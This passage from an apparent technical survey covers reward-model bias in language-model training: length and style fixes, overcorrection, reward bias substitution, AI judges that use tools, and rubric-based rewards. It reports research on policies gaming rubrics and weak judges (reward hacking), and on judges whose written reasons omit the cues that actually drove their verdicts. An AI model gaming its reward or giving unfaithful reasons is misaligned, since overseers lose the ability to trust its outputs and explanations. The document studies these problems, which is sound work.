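The edit therefore lowers an answer's score by (w · p)(p · h), the product of how much the final layer relies on the direction and how strongly the answer activates it. In an invented example, w · p is 0.5, a padded wrong solution scores 6.0 with p · h = 4, and a concise correct one scores 5.0 with p · h = 1. The edit subtracts 2.0 from the first score and 0.5 from the second, so the correct solution now scores higher, 4.5 to 4.0.

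Developers can remove several directions at once if they first make them perpendicular to each other. Removing the length direction narrowed the gap between padded and concise solutions in the arithmetic test without lowering accuracy on the concise ones. Removing the hedging direction worked even better. Each reward model then tended to score the plain answer higher on questions it ranked correctly and the hedged answer higher on questions it got wrong, which is roughly what a developer would want. The method worked less well on sycophancy and preferences for a particular model's style, presumably because no single direction represents them.

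SteerRM, a 2026 method that *Patterning in Practice* uses for comparison, works on finer parts of the activations. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. SteerRM finds the features that respond to Markdown and suppresses them whenever the reward model runs. On one reward model, it raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs by 10.3 points and lowered accuracy on easy pairs by 5.5. Like the projection, it requires no retraining, but it does need an existing sparse autoencoder trained for the same base model.

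### A test of two fixes on selected answers

Lamparth and colleagues tested the score calibration and the length projection on the five reward models from Fein and colleagues' audit. A small policy wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked one. The prompts were primary-school arithmetic problems and general instructions from AlpacaEval.

By the usual measure, the calibration worked almost perfectly. The average absolute correlation between score and length across all AlpacaEval answers fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, it rose:

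| Average over five reward models | No fix | Score calibration | Length direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with length within a prompt, general instructions | 0.103 | 0.116 | 0.035 |
| Correlation with length within a prompt, arithmetic | 0.076 | 0.096 | 0.007 |
| Accuracy of selected arithmetic answers (%) | 62.1 | 61.2 | 62.8 |

The table also reports correlations as absolute values, so it doesn't show their direction. After calibration, four of the five models tended to score shorter answers higher on general instructions, while all five tended to score longer solutions higher in arithmetic.

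The projection's gain in arithmetic comes entirely from the old DeBERTa model, whose accuracy rose from 32.8 to 36.4 percent. None of the other four models changed by more than 0.2 points. On general instructions, answers selected after the projection beat those selected before it 51.5 to 54.4 percent of the time for four models, but only 46.2 percent of the time for the AllenAI model. That model scored longer answers slightly lower before the projection, so it had no preference for length to remove.

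The comparison slightly disadvantages the calibration, because Lamparth and colleagues ran it at a standard strength without tuning it to each model. Three of them also helped develop the projection. Neither point accounts for the first result, that a fix can nearly eliminate the correlation it targets while making the relevant correlation worse.

### Overcorrection

A fix overcorrects when it removes so much of the score's dependence on a feature that the true quality of the chosen answers falls. *Patterning in Practice* contains a striking example. The researchers had trained a reward model on about 74,500 preference pairs, and it strongly favoured elaborate answers. They corrected it in four steps:

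1. They sampled slightly altered copies of the trained network and measured each copy's loss on every training pair and on RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard splits.
2. From the way these losses moved together, they estimated how giving a pair more weight would affect each split. If copies that do well on a pair also tend to do well on hard pairs, extra weight on that pair should help with hard pairs.
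3. They solved for the weights that should raise the loss on easy pairs and lower it on hard ones. About 5 percent of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs the researchers swapped the winner and the loser.
4. They retrained the reward model with the new weights.

For comparison, they tried a correction based on length alone, which gave a pair less weight the longer its winner was relative to its loser. The table shows one run of each. The last two columns give the results of the earlier calculation that separates the influence of substance from that of style.

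| | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 | Substance (*a*) | Style (*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 87.6 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 74.0 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Reweighted by estimated effect | 74.0 | 68.7 | 54.3 | 72.5 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Length-only correction | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 64.6 | 0.43 | −0.34 |

The length-only correction scored best in the hard column, gaining 30 points, but it did so by reversing the bias. The corrected model prefers plain, short answers about half as strongly as the untreated one preferred elaborate ones, and it is worse at judging substance. The full method did much better. It cut the influence of style by more than half without improving the model's judgement of substance or making it much worse.

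The comparison with the length-only correction was unfair because the researchers matched its strength to their own method instead of tuning it. They acknowledge that a weaker version might have achieved a better balance. If style's influence falls in proportion to the correction's strength, about two-thirds of that strength would have eliminated it.

Even the better method had a serious side effect. On RM-Bench's easy pairs for harmless questions that sound dangerous, accuracy fell from 96.3 to 52.2 percent, averaged over five runs. The researchers traced much of the damage to 2,112 training pairs in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. The correction treated these pairs as more cases of an answer winning because of its length, and gave them an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. When the researchers set those weights back to 1, accuracy recovered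 to 83.0 percent. They could find the cause because each weight belongs to a pair that somebody can read, which is an advantage of working on the data. However, the method requires a lot of computation. Estimating the effects took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, although the same weights also worked for a smaller and a larger model in the same family.

On some prompts, the longer answer is better. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) looked separately at prompts for which annotators favour the longer answer. Lamparth and colleagues report that, in this study, balancing the data and giving length its own output each reduced the correlation between score and length, but also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on those prompts. If someone asks for a full list of a drug's side effects, a reward model that ignores length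 can easily prefer an answer that omits half of them.

Overcorrection has two causes. The fix may be too strong, in which case a weaker version will help, or the feature may carry information that the reward model cannot get elsewhere, in which case even a weaker version does harm. To tell these apart, Lamparth and colleagues suggest subtracting only a fraction c of the feature's estimated contribution, trying several values of c between 0 and 1, and measuring the true quality of the optimised policy's answers each time. If some value of c leads to better answers than the untreated reward model does, the full fix was too strong. If none does, the developers should leave the feature in the score.

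### Reward bias substitution

A fix can remove the bias it targets and still do harm, because the policy exploits a different bias. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They define it by comparing two policies that have the same starting policy and KL penalty, one optimised against the original score and the other against the repaired score. Substitution has occurred if the second policy has a different average level of some other spurious feature and its true reward is no higher than the first's.

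An illustration with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Let length and stated confidence each vary with a standard deviation of 1 in the starting policy's answers, with a correlation of −0.5 because longer answers tend to hedge more. The reward model gives a weight of 0.5 to length and 0.3 to confidence. Training with a KL penalty of strength β makes each answer more probable by a factor proportional to e^(score/β). If the features are normally distributed, this moves their averages by

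shift = (covariance × weights) / β

For the original score, the shifts are

- length: (1 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.3)/β = 0.35/β
- confidence: (−0.5 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.3)/β = 0.05/β

The reward for length was holding confidence down, because the policy's longer answers hedged. Deleting the length weight removes that restraint:

| Weight on length | Weight on confidence | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
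| 0.5 (original) | 0.3 | 0.35/β | 0.05/β |
| 0 (deleted) | 0.3 | −0.15/β | 0.30/β |
| −0.2 (overcorrected) | 0.3 | −0.35/β | 0.40/β |

With β = 0.5, deleting the weight on length raises the shift in confidence from 0.1 to 0.6 standard deviations. A test on a fixed dataset would correctly show that the weight on length is gone and the weight on confidence is unchanged, so the developers might well conclude that the fix had no side effects.

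### The possible outcomes

The same comparison between the two policies gives six possible outcomes:

| True reward | No other spurious feature moves | Another spurious feature moves |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | Silent non-operation | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Lamparth and colleagues also point out that, across the whole table, the same kind of fix can belong in different cells depending on the dataset used to estimate it. For example, human raters and language-model judges respond differently to length, so a correction fitted to one group's labels may not suit the other's.

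They prove that no test on a fixed dataset can reliably tell successful mitigation, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection apart. They construct four starting policies and keep everything else the same, including the test data, the reward model, the fix and the true reward. Any score computed from the test data is therefore identical in all four cases, but the four optimised policies fall in different cells of the table. This holds even if the testers know the true reward of every answer in the dataset.

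In a concrete version, the reward model gives one point per unit of length, confidence and accuracy, the true reward is accuracy alone, and the fix removes the points for length. The correlations below are invented and describe the starting policy's answers.

| Length with confidence | Length with accuracy | Effect on confidence | Effect on accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | none | +0.3/β | Successful mitigation |
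| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3/β | +0.3/β | Contaminated success |
| −0.3 | 0.3 | +0.3/β | −0.3/β | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.3 | none | −0.3/β | Overcorrection |

The outcome depends on how features correlate in the policy's own writing, and a benchmark made from other models' answers doesn't contain that information. Adding more test pairs or subjects would not help. The theorem applies to both RM-Bench and the accuracy score of RewardBench 2.

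Accuracy tests also don't detect changes in the spread of the reward model's scores. Deleting a feature usually changes that spread, and halving it has the same effect on training as doubling the KL penalty. A policy may then look better behaved only because it stayed closer to its starting point.

The theorem shows that these failures are possible, not that they are common. Benchmark accuracy still partly predicts the quality of the resulting policies. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025), which Lamparth and colleagues cite, the rank correlation between the two was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Those correlations are high enough to help choose which reward models to try, but too low to confirm that a fix worked.

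A second theorem shows that testers can identify the outcome if they measure the true reward and the average of every other spurious feature in the outputs of both optimised policies. This is nearly true by definition, since those quantities define the outcomes. In practice, testers need a trustworthy gold reward and a complete list of spurious features, and they will never be sure that the list is complete. They can claim at most that no substitution occurred among the features they measured.

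### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To see whether substitution happens in ordinary training, Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. They used the Llama-based Skywork reward model and subtracted a length penalty:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens)/100

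The experiments used three values of λ, with four runs for each, and tested the policies on new questions. For TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions without answer options, the policy also output a confidence level for each answer.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, multiple choice (%) | 60 | 61 | 61 | 62 |
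| Accuracy on TriviaQA (%) | 56 | 56 | 52 | 41 |
| Average stated confidence (%) | 81 | 80 | 82 | 84 |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects (%) | 65 | 58 | 65 | 60 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. At λ = 8, the policy was also more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA, while its multiple-choice accuracy held up. Training without the penalty caused neither problem, so the penalty is responsible. Checking only length and MMLU would have missed both problems.

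The fall in accuracy is better established than the explanation for it. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened from 24 to 43 points, mostly because accuracy fell by 15 points, while confidence rose by only 4. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether the trained policy's scores depended more on confidence, or whether the policy refused more questions. Results also varied a lot between runs, and the 95 percent interval for accuracy at λ = 8 is 29 to 52 percent.

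The penalty was also very strong. At λ = 8, cutting 30 tokens raised the reward by 2.4 points, about as much as the same reward model gave for turning a how-to answer into a list. At λ = 4, the changes in confidence and accuracy were of borderline statistical significance. The experiment is good evidence that a heavy length penalty can damage something nobody was monitoring, but weaker evidence that a light one can.

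Agreement with the user did not change consistently, although there was reason to expect it might. In 14,375 replies by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the post. A correlation like this shows where the pressure could go, but is not enough to predict where it will go.

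### What published fixes have shown

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning:

| Evidence about the optimised policy | Works |
|---|---|
| True reward fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| True reward rose, but without the measurements of other features needed to rule out substitution | 12 |
| No measurement of the change in true reward | 13 |

Two of the five fell into the first group only because of a re-test by Lamparth and colleagues. One of those two is the projection by Fein and colleagues, which still helped four out of five reward models. None of the 30 reported enough to certify a successful mitigation. None measured the optimised policy's confidence either, which is surprising because reward models tend to penalise hedging and a length penalty discourages it further.

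Defenders of targeted fixes can reasonably reply that a fix with side effects can still be a success. If the true reward rises by a useful amount and confidence drifts up slightly, most developers should accept the result and address confidence next. The 12 works that found a better policy support this reply, even if they leave the side effects unmeasured. The definition of substitution is also strict, because any detectable change in any listed feature counts against a fix.

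Some loss of accuracy on easy pairs may also be acceptable. Over five runs, the reweighting in *Patterning in Practice* raised accuracy on hard pairs by 14.2 points and left the overall average almost unchanged. Optimisation tends to produce attractive wrong answers, so a developer who plans to train a policy has reason to care more about hard pairs than easy ones. However, the researchers did not train a policy, and they used RM-Bench both to design the correction and to measure it. On RewardBench 2, a more independent check, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

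The most convincing improvement so far came from better data in general. The Skywork developers' curated preference pairs improved results on hard pairs without sacrificing easy ones, and no single-feature correction has matched that. But the same family of models now penalises padding, so models trained on carefully curated data still need testing.

Targeted fixes are worth trying when the bias is large and the feature has little to do with quality, as with triple spaces between words. They are riskier for length and confidence, which carry information about quality and are linked to each other.

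### Accepting or rejecting a fix

The procedure below builds on Lamparth and colleagues' recommendations.

1. Before applying the fix, write down the feature it targets, the gold measure, the other features to watch and the smallest change that would matter. The list should include at least length, stated confidence and agreement with the user, plus anything suspicious from the audit.
2. Measure the bias among answers to the same prompt, using answers from the policy that the reward model will score. If the bias is negligible there, stop.
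3. Apply the fix and compare the standard deviation of the scores before and after. Rescale the repaired scores to the original spread, so that the fix doesn't also change the effective KL penalty.
4. Repeat the controlled-pair audit and add prompts for which people rightly prefer the longer answer. Reject the fix if it fails on those prompts much more often than the untreated reward model did.
5. Optimise the same starting policy against the original score and against the repaired one, with identical settings. Best-of-n is enough if the product will only select answers. If it will use reinforcement learning, do short training runs with at least four random seeds for each score.
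6. Compare the two sets of outputs on fresh prompts, using a gold measure that does not share the reward model's labels or base model.
7. Repeat the comparison with a starting policy from a different model family. If the fix was fitted to a dataset, refit it on one with a different kind of annotator.

With about 1,600 answers from each policy, there is an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference in accuracy near 50 percent at the usual significance level. Detecting a 10-point difference takes about 400. These figures don't include variation between training runs, which was large in the GRPO experiment, so extra runs may help more than extra questions.

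| Gold measure | Other features | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Steady | Accept the fix |
| Rises | One or more move | Accept it provisionally, check that the moving feature isn't inflating the gold measure, and monitor that feature in the full run |
| No clear change | Steady | Leave the fix out, since it adds complexity for no benefit |
| No clear change | One or more move | Reject it |
| Falls | Steady | Try a quarter, half and three-quarters of the correction, and keep one only if it beats the untreated score |
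| Falls | One or more move | Reject it, and treat the linked features together in the next attempt |

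## Making the reward model state reasons and check criteria

A bare score gives no reasons, so developers who want to correct a score have to infer what influenced it. Alternatively, a generative reward model can write an assessment, or a language model can mark an answer against a rubric item by item. Some judges can also run code or search the web. Each method takes more computation per answer than a bare score and reveals different qualities of the answer.

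| Method | What it can reveal | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Written assessment | Errors that a careful reader would find, such as a skipped step in a proof | Facts the judge doesn't know |
| Rubric | Anything its author thought to list, such as a missing drug warning | Faults nobody listed |
| Running code | Counts, calculations and whether a program passes its tests | Whether the program does what the user meant |
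| Web search | Facts that somebody has published | Unpublished facts and future events |

### Judges that run code or search the web

*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks for a letter to a friend, all in capitals, with the letter O at least 40 times. One candidate letter meets both conditions, and the other slips into lower case. The language model Qwen3-8B, acting as a judge, went through the letters line by line but miscounted, finding 23 Os in the good letter and 20 in the bad one. It then chose the bad one, stating that it had more Os, contrary to its own counts. A judge trained to use code chose the good letter after writing a short program that counted 58 and 60 Os and detected the lower-case text.

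Access to code helps a judge little unless the judge has learned to use it. The table shows what percentage of pairs each of three versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge ranked correctly.

| Test | Text only | Code, no training | Trained to use code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five sets of problems with checkable answers | 65.5 | 65.7 | 75.7 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 61.3 | 52.5 | 68.9 |
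| RM-Bench | 77.9 | 77.3 | 83.7 |

The last column combines the effects of code and training. To separate them, Xu and colleagues trained a text-only judge on the same data. The judge with code was more accurate than the text-only judge on reasoning and instruction following, but slightly worse on chat and safety.

Web search helps a judge less when the judge is already good. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had one model write pairs of long factual answers, then added errors to one answer in each pair. Their tool splits an answer into single facts, searches the web for each one, and passes the findings to the judge. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o picked the answer without the added errors 63 percent of the time without the tool and 81 percent with it. With a more elaborate prompt, which asks the judge to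 write its own answer first, its accuracy was 78 percent without the tool and 80 percent with it. A better prompt alone therefore gave most of the improvement that search gave the simple judge. Human annotators chose correctly in about 77 percent of the cases they didn't call a tie. The tool can also mislead the judge, because a language model interprets the search results and may misread them.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

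Written reasons give developers something to test besides the verdict. Wang and colleagues, the Qwen researchers whose advertising example appeared earlier, measured how many of the reasons given by human experts a model also finds. They started from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts explain their preferences:

1. GPT-5 split each expert's explanation into separate, concrete points and dropped vague ones. The researchers kept comparisons with three to seven points.
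2. The model under test listed five reasons and then gave its verdict.
3. Another language model scored how well each of the five reasons matched each human point, from 0 to 1.
4. The researchers chose the pairing with the highest total score, using each reason and each point at most once. A broad remark such as "more accurate" therefore can't count for several points.

Rationale consistency is the average result over N comparisons:

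RC = (1/N) × Σ (S_k / H_k)

Here S_k is the highest total matching score for comparison k, and H_k is the number of human points. In the advertising example, where o3 and o3-mini gave the same verdict, the experts had made four points. o3 found three of them, for a score of 75 percent, and o3-mini found none.

Among 19 leading models, the best scored only about 0.4. o3 and o3-mini had nearly the same accuracy, but o3-mini's consistency was almost 50 percent lower. The absolute scores are harsh because five reasons can't cover seven points, and a model may give a sound reason that the experts left out. The measure seems dependable for comparing models, because two different matching models gave almost identical scores and rankings held up fairly well on creative writing marked by other annotators (a rank correlation of 0.85).

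Wang and colleagues use the term "deceptive alignment" for reaching the right verdict for the wrong reasons. The plain description is better because nothing in the study suggests an intention to deceive.

### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

The same matching can supply a training reward. Wang and colleagues gave the judge

reward = V × (1/H) × Σ (precision at each matched reason)

where V is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Precision at a reason is the share of reasons matched so far in the list. If the experts made four points and the judge's first and third reasons match, the reward is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. Moving the third reason up to second place raises it to 0.50, so the judge gains by putting the important reasons first.

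Before this training, the judge's rationale consistency was 25.1 percent. Training on verdicts alone lowered it to 21.1 percent, while rewarding reasons too raised it to 37.2 percent. Both judges earned nearly the same reward for correct verdicts during training, so the difference was visible only in their reasons. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18 to 62 percent under verdict-only training, and fell almost to zero when training also rewarded reasons. Checking evidence takes effort, and verdict-only training gives no extra reward for it.

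The improvement carried over unevenly to policies trained with the judge. On creative writing prompts, a policy trained with the reason-rewarded judge scored 69.1 percent, against 62.0 percent for one trained with the verdict-only judge. On hard prompts, the scores were 21.2 and 19.1 percent, with overlapping error ranges. The judge's consistency on creative writing rose only from 23.9 to 25.3 percent, which means that much of what it learned was specific to the kind of data it trained on.

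Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, found a clearer link between reasons and policies. They compared two judges and used each to train the same policy:

| Judge | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 (%) | Correct verdicts with wrong reasons (%) | Policy during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 40.0 | Kept improving |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 | Got much worse |

The policy's reward rose steadily in both runs. Across the judges the researchers tested, accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated at 0.37 with the quality of the resulting policies. The correlation was 0.95 when a verdict counted as correct only if its reason was also right. These correlations cover only a handful of judges, and the researchers had trained several of them specifically to give better reasons, so 0.95 is probably too high for judges in general.

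Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the reference reasons in *R-Align* after being given the correct verdicts. It also assessed whether other judges' reasons matched the references. Its own rate of wrong reasons was the lowest in the study, 5.6 percent on HelpSteer3, which may be partly because most of the references were its own.

In *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the judge starts from the differences between two answers. It sorts them into material ones, which affect facts, reasoning or explicit instructions, and immaterial ones, such as length and decoration that the user didn't ask for. It then turns the material differences into a short rubric, marks both answers on each criterion, and gives a verdict. For the question about the seasons, the judge would treat the cause each answer gives as a material difference and the headings as an immaterial one.

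To produce training examples, a larger model wrote each rubric from the prompt and the list of differences, without seeing the answers, which made it harder to invent criteria that favoured one of them. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the reward again multiplied the correctness of the verdict by how well the judge's reasons matched the reference reasons. Without a cap on how many claims could count, the judge listed 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3. When the researchers added the two rewards instead of multiplying them, the judge could be rewarded for good commentary even when its verdict was wrong, and its rate of wrong reasons was twice as high.

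| Study | Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Verdicts rewarded | Verdicts and reasons rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Human points found (%) | 25.1 | 21.1 | 37.2 |
| R-Align, 14B judge | Correct verdicts with wrong reasons (%) | 40.0 | 46.9 | 29.2 |
| RightDiff, 8B judge | Correct verdicts with wrong reasons (%) | 11.5 | 21.6 | 5.1 |

The levels aren't comparable across the three studies, because each used its own reference reasons and the RightDiff judge had already trained on model examples. But in all three, rewarding only the verdict made the reasons worse, which is good evidence against training a generative reward model on verdicts alone. RightDiff had a smaller effect on policies than on reasons. A policy trained on its preferences won 42.5 percent of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval, compared with 41.5 percent for one trained with a Skywork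 reward model that gives only a score.

### When the stated reasons aren't the ones that count

The reasons a reward model writes down may not be the ones that determine its choice. In that case, training it to write better reasons could improve its explanations without correcting its bad choices.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested six judges by attaching invented dates, either 1950 or 2025, to otherwise unchanged answers. Swapping the dates on factual explanations changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points, yet its written reasons never mentioned the dates. When Claude 3 Haiku judged stories, the change was 71 points, and its reasons never mentioned the dates either. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 mentioned the dates in about half of their reasons on factual questions, but almost never on stories. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had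 already reported similar omissions. The judges in the 2026 study are old, and newer ones may mention such cues more often, but developers shouldn't assume so without testing.

A judge's reasons can also change while its verdict stays the same. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) showed judges pairs of summaries with true labels, swapped labels, meaningless badges or no labels. The labels influenced both verdicts and explanations. Their remedy is to have the judge write notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source, then lock the notes and score only from them. This made judgements much more stable, but a judge that already favours one summary can still write more favourable notes about it.

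The training studies had mixed results. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the judge's reasons but not its verdict, it produced verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. A model can evidently learn to write the experts' reasons without basing its verdicts on them. RightDiff doesn't rule this out, because it separates the rubric from the answers only when producing training examples. In use, the judge writes its criteria with both answers in its input.

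The correlation in *R-Align*, however, is evidence that a judge's stated reasons are related to what it rewards. If they were unrelated, checking the reasons should not help predict which policies improve. The same correlation could arise because more capable judges both write better reasons and choose better answers, but the reasons would still be useful for comparing judges.

Developers can test a stated reason with a controlled pair of answers. If the judge cites a wrong date as its reason for rejecting an answer, they can correct only the date and run the judge again. If the error affected the verdict, the judge should rate the corrected answer higher. If its ratings hardly change over many such corrections, but do change when the headings are removed, they depend on the headings rather than the stated reasons.

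### How a policy exploits a rubric

Rubrics turn a vague overall judgement into smaller ones that people can inspect. With w as the weight of a criterion, the usual score is

score = (total w of wanted features present + total w of unwanted features absent) / total w of all criteria

A policy can raise this score by exploiting mistakes in the marking or gaps in the rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues studied the two separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) to mark its answers against the rubric. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same answers but was not used in training.

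At regular checkpoints, the researchers calculated the weighted share of the policy's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical (%) | 82.9 | 92.1 |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science (%) | 75.8 | 92.1 |
| New credits the panel rejected, medical (%) | Rose from 39 to 65 | 15 to 21, no upward trend |
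| New credits the panel rejected, science (%) | Rose from 63 to 75 | 19 to 28, no upward trend |

Before training, the weak judge gave credit that the panel's majority refused in only about 10 percent of its medical marks. The share is so much higher among new credits because training reinforces whatever earns credit, including the judge's mistakes. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

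A strong judge made about one-seventh as many of these mistakes, but of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions. In 36 percent of cases, a criterion asked for several things and the judge gave credit for meeting only some of them. In 35 percent, the judge credited something the answer never stated. In the remaining 29 percent, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. Rubric authors can reduce the largest group by asking for one thing per criterion, for example by splitting "Names the drug and its maximum dose" into two criteria.

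Three frontier judges are expensive to run at every checkpoint, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample answers, and measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. Across all four runs, the signal's correlation with the panel's score ranged from 0.91 to 0.97, and its best point always fell within 100 training steps of the panel's. With the weak judge, the training score kept rising, so it gave no warning that the panel's score had passed its best point. The signal can help developers decide when to stop training, but it can't reveal what the rubric leaves out.

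### Why rewarding presence favours long answers

Even with the strong judge, gaps in the rubric led to answers that were worse by other measures. On medical questions, the three panel models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4 percent when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

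The weights given to the criteria may explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2 percent of the weight, while those that require the judge to verify a claim or that penalise unwanted content carried only 8.6 percent. An extra sentence can satisfy another criterion of the first kind, and it almost never undoes one that the answer has already met. Padding therefore doesn't lower the score unless some other criterion penalises it.

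A hypothetical rubric has nine criteria that each check whether an answer covers a topic, and one that says "makes no false claims", all with a weight of 1. A short, accurate answer that covers five of the nine topics scores 6 out of 10. A long answer that covers eight topics and makes two false claims scores 8. The false-claims criterion would need a weight of more than 3 for the accurate answer to score higher. For a dangerous error, it is safer to let one failed criterion set the whole score to zero, so that coverage cannot offset it.

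Rubric writers tend to write presence criteria, which check whether an answer mentions something, because listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead. The rubrics physicians wrote for HealthBench follow the same pattern, with 76.1 percent of the weight on presence criteria.

The explanation fits the training results, in which answers grew longer and contained more false claims. But Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain with different weights, so they haven't shown that the weights caused the decline. They also ran each configuration only once. The judges without a rubric were language models with biases of their own. Still, the same three models judged with and without the rubric, so the rubric must account for the reversal in their verdicts.

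### Preferences that criteria miss

A rubric can include only what somebody is able to put into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much that leaves out. They gathered 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements that people had made in the ordinary course of things, such as merging code, accepting papers, awarding prizes and upvoting jokes. From these they built 42 prediction tasks in seven fields and compared three kinds of predictor:

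- programs that check properties of the text, such as whether code passes its tests
- programs together with written criteria that a language model marks
- a learned scorer, trained on past decisions, that reads both the text and the marks

They measured each predictor's AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen other one. Guessing gives 0.5, so the share of predictable preference that criteria capture is

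share = (AUC of criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of learned scorer − 0.5)

For upvotes on stories in a Reddit writing forum, the criteria scored 0.665 and the learned scorer 0.792. The criteria's margin above 0.5 was therefore 57 percent of the learned scorer's (0.165/0.292). Spangher and colleagues call the rest the articulability gap.

For whole fields, criteria captured at least 85 percent of predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61 and 85 percent in humour, fiction and peer review. Single tasks varied more, and criteria missed up to 28 percent in one coding task and up to 26 percent in one mathematics task. Criteria did best on experts' selections and worst on popular votes, and they missed nothing measurable on best-of lists for stories.

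These figures reflect what people chose, which may differ from the quality the reward model is meant to judge. Citation counts partly reflect fashion, and an accepted mathematics answer may not be the most rigorous one. Programs that checked correctness barely predicted which mathematics answers people accepted, with an AUC of at most 0.55.

When the learned scorer and the criteria disagreed about which of two papers was cited more, the scorer was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria. When they disagreed about which mathematics answer was accepted, the ratio was 1.4. The scorer chose better than the criteria in 13 of 16 such tasks.

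### Tacit judgement or spurious features

A learned scorer that outperforms a rubric may have learned aspects of quality that nobody can put into words, or it may be relying on spurious features. Spangher and colleagues took several steps to tell these possibilities apart.

The researchers first searched for features that predict the labels without reflecting quality. In some tests, they looked for traces of circumstances outside the text, such as the time of posting. In others, they checked whether a feature still predicted the label after they controlled for known confounds such as genre. A language model then judged whether each feature they found measured the work or its circumstances. The researchers tested this procedure by planting artefacts of their own, including a footnote mark on 55 percent of the preferred jokes and 15 percent of the rest. The procedure detected all of them. They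 handled each spurious feature by comparing only texts that were alike in that feature, deleting it from the text, or subtracting its estimated contribution from the score.

Another possibility was that the criteria did badly because the researchers had missed some good ones. To estimate the value of those still missing, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to count animals they haven't caught:

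value still missing ≤ G × μ/(1 − μ)

G is the gain from the latest round of searching, and μ is the chance that the next criterion proposed will be new. If the last round raised the AUC by 0.004 and one proposal in five was new, the missing criteria would raise it by at most another 0.001. The bound assumes that searches find the most valuable criteria first. For the Reddit stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, with an estimated ceiling of 0.668. Using better language models to mark the criteria would have raised the AUC by at most 0.031 on any task.

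Correcting for spurious features made more difference. On the story task, it lowered the learned scorer's AUC from 0.79 towards an estimated limit of 0.73. If both limits are right, the scorer's real lead over the criteria is about 0.06, half of what it first appeared to be, and the other half came from features the researchers consider spurious. A developer who trained a scorer on upvotes without these controls would have mistaken the whole lead for taste.

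What remains could still include confounds that neither the tests nor the language model detected, but some of it looks like merit. Two people read 50 texts per task that did much better with the scorer than on the criteria. They found qualities in the text itself in 62 percent, mostly clear writing or a surprising turn, and qualities relative to other work in 22 percent, mostly novelty. The readers could spot these qualities but often struggled to describe them more precisely.

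The case for a learned scorer is therefore strongest when people write the candidates and the scorer only selects among them, as in the study. It is weaker for training a policy, because Spangher and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning, and doing so would push the policy toward exactly the features that their controls had to remove. A policy can exploit a rubric too, but people can read the exploited criterion and rewrite it, which they cannot do with a learned scorer's weights.

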